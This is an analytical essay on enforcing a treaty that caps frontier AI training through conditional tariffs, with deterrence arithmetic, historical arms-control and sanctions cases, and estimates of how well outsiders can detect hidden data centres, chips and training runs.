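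Pressure can also make it harder for a government to back down. Norris (2010), in *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics*, describes how Beijing pressured Taiwanese companies around the 2000 presidential election and warned voters against choosing a candidate who favoured independence. The companies quickly gave in. After the vote, the computer maker Acer's products disappeared from mainland shelves, and its chairman travelled to the mainland to pledge support for reunification. But Norris judges that the warning angered voters and helped the candidate Beijing opposed to win. Beijing did better in 2005, when it removed tariffs on Taiwanese fruit and won over some of the farmers who had backed the ruling party. A conditional tariff also works through exporters, who may want to give in but fail to persuade their government.

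China does sometimes yield to economic pressure. Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) recounts that Beijing gave in to demands from the Trump administration as late as 2018. In 2024, when Western governments threatened sanctions on anyone dealing with certain Russian companies, Chinese banks stopped transactions with their Russian counterparts, which held up payments between the two countries for almost a year. But neither case involved a demand as large as a strict cap on AI training, and a bank that drops Russian customers gives up much less than a government that stops building frontier AI.

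Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an accord whose members cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure. Finke assumes that the great powers would then face only minor material pressure to comply, and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. This deliberately pessimistic assumption still leaves trade a role, because reputation matters more to a state that expects to keep trading.

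### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Both arguments so far concern a government that breaks the accord deliberately. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that this is unusual and that states generally try to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most failures to unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative skill, or the time it takes to change what happens inside a country. They regarded sanctions as costly and seldom effective, and preferred regular reporting, technical help and talks over what the treaty requires.

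The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but thought this was because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. When a treaty requires a large change, each party has more to gain by cheating, and the others need a bigger punishment to prevent it.

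If Chayes and Chayes are right, a tariff would often penalize the wrong country. A poor member might miss a filing date because it has no register of its AI chips, and a 10% surcharge would not provide one. Unclear wording could cause disputes even among the richest members. If a company trained a model just below the cap and then used the same amount of computing power again for further training, one government might count a single run and another might count two. The parties would need to settle such definitions before a customs service could apply the tariff fairly.

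Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's view gives more support to penalties in principle, but it also implies that the penalty for breaking a strict cap may have to be very large. Incapacity would be a poor excuse for the United States or China. On their view, early success in getting every member to file its reports under threat of a tariff would be little evidence that the same threat could limit training.

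Both accounts can be right about different countries. An accord with more than a hundred members would include many governments that need help with the paperwork and two that might be strongly tempted to cheat, and a uniform tariff would not suit either group very well.

### Partial detection and marginal incentives

Defenders of a tariff can reply that outsiders do not need to catch every breach. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can be imperfect, and how good it must be depends on how tempting it is to cheat. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, American officials accepted the treaty knowing that the agreed inspections would let the Soviets hide some violations. Although that treaty had inspectors, the warship treaties had none.

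The level of the cap affects how much detection is enough. Coe and Vaynman note that it takes less monitoring to hold a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons than to zero, because a few extra weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Similarly, an AI cap near the current frontier might be easier to enforce from outside than one far below it, because a cheat would gain a smaller lead, but the higher cap would also restrain development less.

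A second reply is that a tariff only has to outweigh the difference in value between cheating and complying, not the whole value of frontier AI. Complying has value too, and Baker and colleagues cite the history of arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can lead rivals to cooperate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values breaking the cap at $10 billion a year and mutual restraint at $9 billion. A tariff that costs it $2 billion a year reduces the value of an open breach to $8 billion, which is less than the value of restraint, so it complies.

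This reply works for states that are close to indifferent, and it weakens premise 3 of the vital-interest argument. But the government values mutual restraint at $9 billion only if it believes its rivals are complying. If it begins to suspect a secret American or Chinese programme, that value may fall to $3 billion, and the same tariff no longer changes its decision. A defender who uses this reply must still show that each side can see enough of what the other is doing.

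### The facts that would settle it

The disagreement depends partly on how much outsiders can detect. The argument for requiring inspections first is much weaker if intelligence agencies and satellites can find most large training runs. But if a state can spread a run across many ordinary-looking sites, a tariff may be useful only against open breaches.

The history of economic threats would help test the vital-interest argument. The Global Research Institute's collection calls the American record mixed, crediting sanctions with helping to end apartheid in South Africa and listing Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela among the failures. The most useful cases for AI are those in which the target had a lot to lose by giving in. Threats that succeeded without sanctions being imposed also matter, and a record of sanctions alone would omit them.

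Credibility is also a problem, because a government that finds a breach may not impose the tariff. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington tends to overlook violations of arms agreements to protect the negotiations. Difficulty lifting a tariff would also weaken it, because a government that expects the tariff whatever it does has no reason to comply. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist writing in the Global Research Institute's collection, finds that American sanctions are easy to impose and hard to lift.

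Finally, both arguments depend on how much the tariff would cost each side once exporters reroute their goods and the target retaliates. A tariff large enough to hurt the target might also hurt the sender's own importers so much that the sender gives up first.

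## When a tariff threat deters a hidden breach

A tariff can deter a hidden breach even if the sender misses most breaches. What matters is how much more the target expects to lose by cheating than by complying, and whether the difference outweighs what it would gain. The calculation needs five quantities:

- L is what the surcharge would cost the target in a year.
- p is the chance that the sender finds a breach when the target is cheating.
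- f is the chance of a false alarm when the target is complying.
- q is the chance that the sender imposes the surcharge after finding a breach.
- B is what the target gains in a year from cheating.

A cheating state expects to lose pqL a year to the tariff. A complying state expects to lose fqL, because the sender may accuse it wrongly. The difference is the reward for complying, and the threat deters only if

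qL(p − f) > B

Suppose, with invented figures, that the surcharge would cost the target $20 billion a year and that the sender imposes it after half of its accusations (q = 0.5). The sender detects 30% of breaches and accuses an innocent state 10% of the time. A state that cheats then expects to lose $3 billion a year, and one that complies expects to lose $1 billion. Complying saves $2 billion a year, so a government that expects to gain $5 billion from secret training will cheat.

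If an inspector raises p to 0.9 and lowers f to 0.02, a cheat expects to lose $9 billion from the same tariff and a complier $0.2 billion. The reward for complying rises to $8.8 billion, so the same government complies. Without the inspector, the sender would need a tariff costing the target $88 billion a year to get the same result.

For an open breach, p is 1 and f is close to 0, so the original $20 billion tariff gives a reward of about $10 billion without an inspector. A government that gains more than that from a breach will break the accord openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

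Polinsky and Shavell (2008) derive a similar condition for fines in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement. Missed breaches weaken deterrence by lowering what a cheating state expects to pay, and false alarms weaken it by raising what a compliant state expects to pay, which reduces the gain from complying. If the sender is as likely to accuse a compliant state as a cheating one, a tariff of any size will fail to deter cheating.

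The target can also lower p. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. In the example, a cheat that halves its chance of discovery from 30% to 15% cuts its expected loss by $1.5 billion, so it would pay $1 billion for that concealment. If the sender doubles the tariff, the same concealment is worth $3 billion.

### Why a higher tariff can drive out honest states

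The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a government can save on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. The idea is attractive for an accord without inspectors, since a country can raise a tariff much more easily than it can get into a foreign data centre.

But a higher rate also raises the honest state's expected loss. If the sender doubles the surcharge and the target's loss doubles with it, the reward for complying rises from $2 billion to $4 billion, but the complier's expected loss rises from $1 billion to $2 billion. At the $88 billion tariff that would replace the inspector, an honest state would expect to lose $4.4 billion a year. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities, which in this case means belonging to the accord.

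Let V be what a complying state gains each year from membership before it counts the cost of false alarms. It stays only if V is larger than fqL. The sender therefore needs a tariff high enough to deter cheats but low enough to keep honest members, and such a tariff exists only if

B / V < (p − f) / f

The tariff rate and q have both dropped out, so raising the rate cannot make up for evidence that barely distinguishes cheating from compliance. With p at 0.3 and f at 0.1, the right side is 2, so no tariff can work if cheating is worth more than twice as much as membership. With the inspector, the right side is 44.

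Members could discourage leaving by taxing imports from every non-member, as in Nordhaus's climate club. That might keep a small exporter in the agreement after one or two false alarms. But states would consider the risk of false alarms before joining, when no club yet exists to tax them for staying out.

False alarms could also lead the accuser to break the accord. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that wrongly believes it has caught a rival may go beyond raising tariffs, abandon the agreement and start its own project.

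### Two false alarms in arms control

In the late 1990s, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Geumchang-ri. The vast amount of excavated soil led some to believe the site could hold a reactor or a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. North Korea at first said it stored food there, and it demanded $300 million for access.

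North Korea dropped the demand in March 1999, and 14 American specialists spent a week at the site that May, the Arms Control Association reported. They found empty tunnels. NTI estimates that the country received about $300 million worth of food after the inspection, although Washington insisted that its food aid was humanitarian.

A tariff triggered by the excavation would have penalised North Korea for the digging alone. The visit corrected the mistaken suspicion, but it took months to arrange. An AI accord without inspectors would have no such visit, and a large unexplained building with a heavy power supply could remain under suspicion for years.

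The error over Iraq had much worse consequences. Soon after the 2003 invasion, it became evident that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, as Helfont (2023) recounts in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. Neither case gives a value for f in AI, but both show that governments can misread a secretive state even when they give it a great deal of attention.

### A tariff that arrives after the training

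The condition so far assumes that cheating yields a gain each year until the sender responds. But a secret training run may produce a finished model before anybody notices. A run that reaches the cap might take only a month, while the sender might need a year to find the run, agree that it happened and raise its tariffs.

Suppose one secret run is worth $10 billion to the cheating state, and the surcharge lasts a fixed number of years. With the original figures, each year of surcharge adds $2 billion to the reward for complying, so the surcharge would have to last more than five years to deter the run. A five-year surcharge would also raise the honest state's expected loss from false alarms to $5 billion. If the surcharge begins late, it must last even longer, because governments usually care less about losses that fall after the next election or leadership change.

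Lifting the tariff is also awkward, because a state cannot undo a training run. It could promise to delete the model but keep a copy of the files. If the sender lifts the tariff in return for a promise to do no more secret training, a state that cheated may pay for a few months and keep what it gained. A falsely accused state has no secret training to stop, so it has nothing to give up in return for relief.

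Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader must find out and restart before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, the leader has 12 months to do this at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. The time shrinks because the follower has more computing power by then, even though the gap in capability is unchanged.

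Gan gives the follower a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 if the leader catches it cheating and restarts the race. A 32% chance of detection in time is just enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But if the follower cheats anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. So a detection rate that makes cheating worse than compliance on average may still give the leader little protection against a government that cheats anyway.

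In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is a renewed race, and nobody can punish the cheat once it has succeeded. A tariff might provide that later punishment. If it cut the payoff from successful cheating from 3.2 to 2.8, a detection chance of about 17% would be enough to deter cheating. This calculation extends Gan's example to tariffs and assumes that the new AI model has not made the cheat strong enough to ignore the tariff.

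A tariff would more easily offset a short-lived advantage. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. But that estimate is for a world in which many companies are racing. If an agreement held everyone else back, a cheater might keep its lead for longer.

Faster detection directly reduces the gain from a hidden breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, argues that stability depends on how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. With checks in near real time, the defector might have only hours to do something decisive. A tariff that begins a year later cannot replace fast detection, because the defector keeps its head start.

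### Green and Porter's model of punishment without cheating

One way to sustain cooperation is to threaten to end it permanently after any sign of cheating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses a repeated game with this threat and applies it to AI governance, assuming no false alarms and no outside sanctions. False alarms make permanent punishment much less attractive. If the chance of a false alarm were 10% a year, an agreement whose members all complied would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

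*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) works out how cooperation could survive such errors. Its example is a cartel whose firms agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. When the price drops, a firm may have cheated by producing more, or customers may have bought less.

The firms choose a trigger price in advance. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. A firm that secretly produces more earns extra profit now but makes this costly period more likely. With the right trigger price and period length, the added risk cancels the extra profit, so no firm cheats.

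But demand falls from time to time, and the firms still punish each other when it does, even though they know nobody cheated. Each can work out that cheating would have been unprofitable. If they ignored the low price for that reason, cheating would become profitable and the cartel would fail.

Green and Porter illustrate this with figures close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. If each normal week carried a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war, and each price war lasted ten weeks, the cartel would have about one a year and spend a fifth of its time in them, even if nobody cheated.

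For an AI accord, this suggests that an occasional surcharge on an innocent state does not necessarily mean the accord is failing. It also suggests that the surcharge should have a fixed end date, at least when the evidence is uncertain. An innocent state could then wait out the penalty without having to confess to or stop something it never did. The surcharge should last just long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, because any extra time also punishes wrongly accused states.

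The model also gives a reason for automatic triggers. Officials who suspect a false alarm will be tempted to waive the surcharge, and if they always do, the threat no longer deters. An automatic trigger raises q to 1, which in the original example doubles the reward for complying to $4 billion but also doubles the honest state's expected loss to $2 billion.

Discretion can be better if officials have a good way to check the alarm. Suppose they impose the surcharge after 50% of correct findings but only 20% of false ones. The reward for complying is then $2.6 billion, and the honest state's expected loss is only $0.4 billion. The discretionary tariff deters less than the automatic one but is much easier for honest states to accept. This advantage disappears if officials use their discretion mainly to spare allies.

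Later economists refined Green and Porter's rule. *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010) quotes David Pearce's explanation that a wider trigger with a milder penalty is generally less efficient because it separates good behaviour from bad less well. A sender could apply this by acting only on strong evidence. If the stricter standard lowered p from 0.3 to 0.2 and f from 0.1 to 0.02, the reward for complying would fall slightly, from $2 billion to $1.8 billion, while the honest state's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $0.2 billion.

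In Green and Porter's cartel model, firms cannot single out a cheat, so they all suffer. A tariff, by contrast, can target one country, and the country imposing it may even profit, as in Nordhaus's model.

*Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009) models a case in which the country imposing a tariff also decides whether there was a breach. Two countries can hide trade barriers, and each receives unreliable private evidence about the other. If a country could impose a short, profitable tariff after announcing a breach, it would announce one regardless of its evidence. The prospect of a tariff war afterwards deters false accusations.

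A third party that publishes its own findings removes this difficulty. Park finds that with such a third party, and when punishments are rare, the best penalty is the shortest one, with the tariff falling only on the suspected cheat. By analogy, a government that relies on its own secret intelligence to enforce an AI agreement might have to accept some retaliation for its accusations to be believed. With a trusted verification body, the members could use a shorter and narrower surcharge.

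### Proof, a proxy or a failure to show compliance

Governments also have to decide what triggers the surcharge. They could require proof of a breach, such as training records from a whistleblower, or accept an observable proxy, such as an undeclared data centre above a certain size. Or they could put the burden of proof on the target state and apply the surcharge unless it shows that it has complied.

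| Breach | Proof of breach | Observable proxy | Failure to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to join | The list of members is enough | Unnecessary | A poor fit, since a non-member has promised nothing |
| Failing to report | The missed date is enough | Unnecessary | The missing report is the failure |
| Reporting falsely | Someone must find evidence that contradicts the report | Chip purchases exceed the declared stock | The state must explain gaps in its figures |
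| Training in secret | Proof may come late or never | An undeclared data centre uses a lot of power | The state must show that it has no hidden cluster |

The difficulty is all in the last two rows. Requiring proof protects honest states but lets most cheats escape the tariff. If p were 0.1 and f were 0.01, the $20 billion tariff would make complying worth only $0.9 billion, and the expected cost to honest states would be $0.1 billion.

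A proxy catches more cheats but also more innocent states. With p at 0.4 and f at 0.2, the reward and the honest state's expected loss would both be $2 billion. Cheats can learn to avoid triggering the proxy, perhaps by splitting a run among smaller sites, while a hospital network with a large new data centre has no reason to do so. Over time, p may therefore fall while f stays the same.

The parties could improve a proxy by banning it outright. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it only if the tank leaks. The first approach can be easier to enforce and needs a smaller penalty. An AI accord could likewise make an undeclared cluster a breach whatever its owner used it for, as Scher and colleagues do with their limit of 16 unmonitored chips. The sender might then act before a training run had finished, though it would still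 have to find the cluster.

The United States already reverses the burden of proof in customs law. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that anything produced wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region falls under the import ban on goods made with forced labour, as U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics* explains. Importers must rebut the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence, according to Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy*.

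This rule lets customs officers stop shipments without proving what happened in a factory they cannot visit, but the share they later release has varied widely. By December 2023, officers had stopped 6,315 shipments and released 2,724 (43%), according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023). In the 2025 fiscal year, they stopped about 7,325 and released about 6.5%, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports.

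These figures do not give a false-alarm rate. Some importers won release by showing that the law did not apply to their goods, and a refused shipment may have complied with the law but been badly documented. Mondaq says it is unclear whether officials have started to demand stronger evidence. A state under an AI accord would face the same uncertainty about how much proof the country threatening tariffs would accept from year to year.

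The European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports is gentler. When a producer lacks verified figures, officials use a default estimate of its emissions plus a markup of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Finnish Customs' *Implementing Regulation on determining default values for the CBAM into force* (2026) confirms that the default-value rules have applied since 1 January 2026. An AI accord could similarly put a small, rising surcharge on states without verified compute records, and the country imposing it would not have to accuse anyone of cheating.

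A producer can avoid the default charge only if accredited outsiders verify its actual emissions. A steelmaker can invite them in to measure one plant, but a state accused of secret training has to show that no hidden cluster exists anywhere on its territory, which is much harder.

The value of this trigger depends almost entirely on whether honest states have an acceptable way to prove they are complying. If they do, p might be 0.8 and f 0.05, and the reward for complying would be $7.5 billion. If security concerns stop most honest states from opening their sites, f might rise to 0.6. The reward would then fall to $2 billion, and an honest state would expect to lose $6 billion a year, so it would probably leave the agreement.

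A state that has cheated in the past will disclose little if every admission prolongs the tariff. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraqi leaders found between 1991 and 2003 that disclosing more about their weapons programmes made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but that continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The sender would have to promise relief for a full account, even an embarrassing one, and the state would have to believe the promise.

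The penalty for one breach can also affect whether states commit another. Suppose the $20 billion surcharge applies equally to missing and false reports. A state that files nothing expects to lose $10 billion, because everybody can see that its report is missing. If it files a false report instead, it expects to lose only $3 billion. Nearly every member would then file a report, but states with something to hide would have a strong reason to lie. A lower surcharge for missing reports would narrow this difference, but more states might then file nothing and pay.

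## What outsiders can detect without inspectors

Nobody has measured how likely an outsider would be to catch a secret training run, or to accuse a state that had complied. Researchers have published rough estimates for two parts of detection, finding large data centres and tracing AI chips to their owners. They know much less about how to tell from outside what a data centre is doing.

Proving a breach of the cap takes three steps, and the evidence gets weaker at each one. An outsider has to find the chips, show that they are training a model rather than serving customers, and then estimate how much compute a single run used.

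### Data centres from above

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use this to estimate the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can pick out.

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. They need large chillers or an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site stands out from above. A site with a thousand H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

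The 10 MW limit comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The test measured missed data centres, not false alarms. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and many of them would have had nothing to do with AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. A sender that suspected every large, hot building would accuse many innocent owners.

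These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a cluster at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

Large data centres take many months to build, so a sender may spot one before it trains anything. The sender can then check whether the target has declared the site. An omission suggests a false report but does not prove secret training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images similarly, as an independent check on public listings that vary in completeness and accuracy.

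A thorough search would take a lot of work. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centres, but the sites it has identified hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

Whether a missed cluster matters depends on the cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set the cap at 10^25 or 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each cap if its chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

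| Hidden cluster | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 9 months | 78 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 months |

With a cap of 10^24, a cluster far too small for satellites to detect could break the accord in a month. If the cap were 10^27, a cluster barely large enough to detect would need eight years, and a government might lose interest before then. Using newer chips or several hidden sites together would shorten that time.

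Outside evidence is much better for detecting violations of a high cap than of a low one, but a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow training runs about 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

### What the chips are doing

A long training run draws a heavy and steady electrical load, which might help identify it. But the best evidence is in the electricity company's records, which a state that refuses inspectors is unlikely to hand over. From outside, a sender can photograph power lines and substations or measure a building's heat with infrared cameras.

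Even full records of power use would leave a lot of doubt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or other heavy computing. Ansari also reports that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Small training runs are even harder to detect. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary mid-sized businesses have loads of about that size.

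Software can do better when it has access to the computers. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network traffic and chip activity, but only in cloud systems whose operators cooperated. Even 95% accuracy may be too low for a tariff trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 data centres are training in secret, and the classifier is right 95% of the time both for those 10 and for the other 990. It would correctly flag nine or ten data centres and wrongly flag about 50.

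Estimating the compute behind one run is even harder. Epoch AI infers a data centre's capacity partly from its cooling equipment, and TechSpot reports that the estimate can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. A site that appears to hold 10,000 chips might therefore hold 5,000 or 20,000. The sender would also have to work out how many chips the run used and for how long. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal which companies were using it or how heavily.

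An outsider could answer most of these questions with the data centre's own usage logs. War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could compel owners to hand them over, but the sender would then no longer be relying on outside evidence.

### Counting and tracing chips

Chips are easier to track than training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas computing hardware is physical and governments can restrict access to it. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of them, three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

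A sender with access to production and sales records can compare the chips a country's companies bought with the stock the country declares. A gap may mean the report is false, and may also show that the state has enough undeclared chips for a secret run. The comparison would probably take months, because chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies before anyone switches them on.

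Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s could reach even the cap of 10^27 in about a month.

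A more optimistic estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly supervise AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), its forecasters think the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million unlocated. They assume that both governments have agreed to a deal and can access customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects.

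Chip smuggling is a more practical test. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers face criminal penalties, and the government has a strong interest in catching them. In 2025, a think tank searched three Chinese online marketplaces and still found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS 2025).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000.

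Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from the known cases by assuming what share of smuggling is detected. Its median assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 25% is therefore an informed guess about the share of smuggled volume that is detected, not an estimate of the chance of catching a state that breaks an AI accord. It still suggests that a powerful government can miss a great deal, even when the goods are physical and their main supplier is one of its own companies.

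Discovery can also be slow. American prosecutors allege that several employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment that made these allegations public came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company. A secret training run could begin and end in that time.

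The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows the risk of a false alarm. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The gap is suspicious, and Epoch AI includes it among the allegations, but it does not prove that the chips went to China. They might also be in storage, on their way to another site or with a lawful buyer. And to make its count, Nvidia needed access to records or buildings, which a hostile state could refuse.

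Sales records will become less useful if China makes more of its own chips, because American officials can demand records from Nvidia but not from Huawei. Beijing likewise cannot demand Nvidia's records of American chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total compute an unanswered question and tries to count every chip the country has acquired by any route.

### American rules on chip location

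Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips after export. Companies might do this through inspections, their own statements about where the chips are, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Scher and Thiergart describe how signals could show roughly where a chip is. The chip answers messages from servers in known places, and its reply time limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, there and back, must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. That would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell neighbouring buildings apart.

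In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Republicans wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement on limiting exports to China. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still considering their options. Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive that week about how its chips might have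 reached China, and how many, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits.

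The law would only partly help an AI accord. It covers chips that leave the United States, so Beijing would learn nothing from it about the chips in American data centres. It also would not cover chips that Chinese companies make and use at home. Knowing where a chip is does not show whether it is training a model. If a chip stops replying, a smuggler may have taken it, but it may also have broken down or be sitting in a warehouse.

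### Spies and whistleblowers

An engineer who worked on a secret run may know its purpose, size and start date, which satellites cannot show. An intercepted message might reveal that a ministry left a data centre out of its report. Human sources and intercepted communications are therefore the only outside evidence likely to establish how much compute an unannounced run used.

Human sources are also unpredictable, since one might come forward before training starts, ten years afterwards or never. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A formal programme also needs the target's cooperation, since somebody has to tell its engineers whom to contact and protect them when they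 do. Without such a programme, the sender has to rely on leaks and defectors.

Some proposed deterrence schemes depend on this kind of intelligence. Under one, known as MAIM, the United States and China would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is for rivals to see each other's progress. Tariffs would have the same problem, though imposing a tariff because of a mistaken report would do less damage than sabotage.

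Mistaken reports may become more common. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, warns intelligence officers to watch for fabricators using AI. A fabricator is a source who invents information, often for money, and AI makes it easier to fake convincing training logs. The article also predicts that AI will strengthen the surveillance that catches spies, which would make officers' fieldwork harder. The sender could therefore have fewer real sources as well as more false ones.

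### What a released model gives away

When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and estimate how much compute it took to train. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Anyone can count the parameters if the company publishes the model's files, but usually only the company knows the number of tokens.

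Suppose a published model has 40 billion active parameters. Training it on 4 trillion tokens would take about 0.96 × 10^24 FLOP, just under Scher and colleagues' cap. Training it on 5 trillion would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, clearly over the cap. Outsiders would probably see little difference between the two models.

A company with better algorithms may also release a surprisingly good model without exceeding the cap, and a rival government could mistake the company's skill for cheating. A model's abilities are more useful for spotting large discrepancies. If a country reports only enough compute for a few small training runs and its companies then release several models near the frontier, its report deserves a closer look.

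ChinaTalk checked its count of Chinese chips in a similar way, by estimating how much compute China would need to train its models and serve them to users. But outsiders get this evidence only after training has finished, and they get none if a government keeps a model for its own use.

### Methods that need the target's help

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into national technical means, which a state can use alone, and methods that depend on access or special hardware. Rerunning part of a declared training job to check the declaration requires access.

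Hardware could let a state prove its compliance without inspectors reading its models or data. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design, meant for existing data centres and for rival states that distrust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, but one of its schemes would need special equipment inside the data centres.

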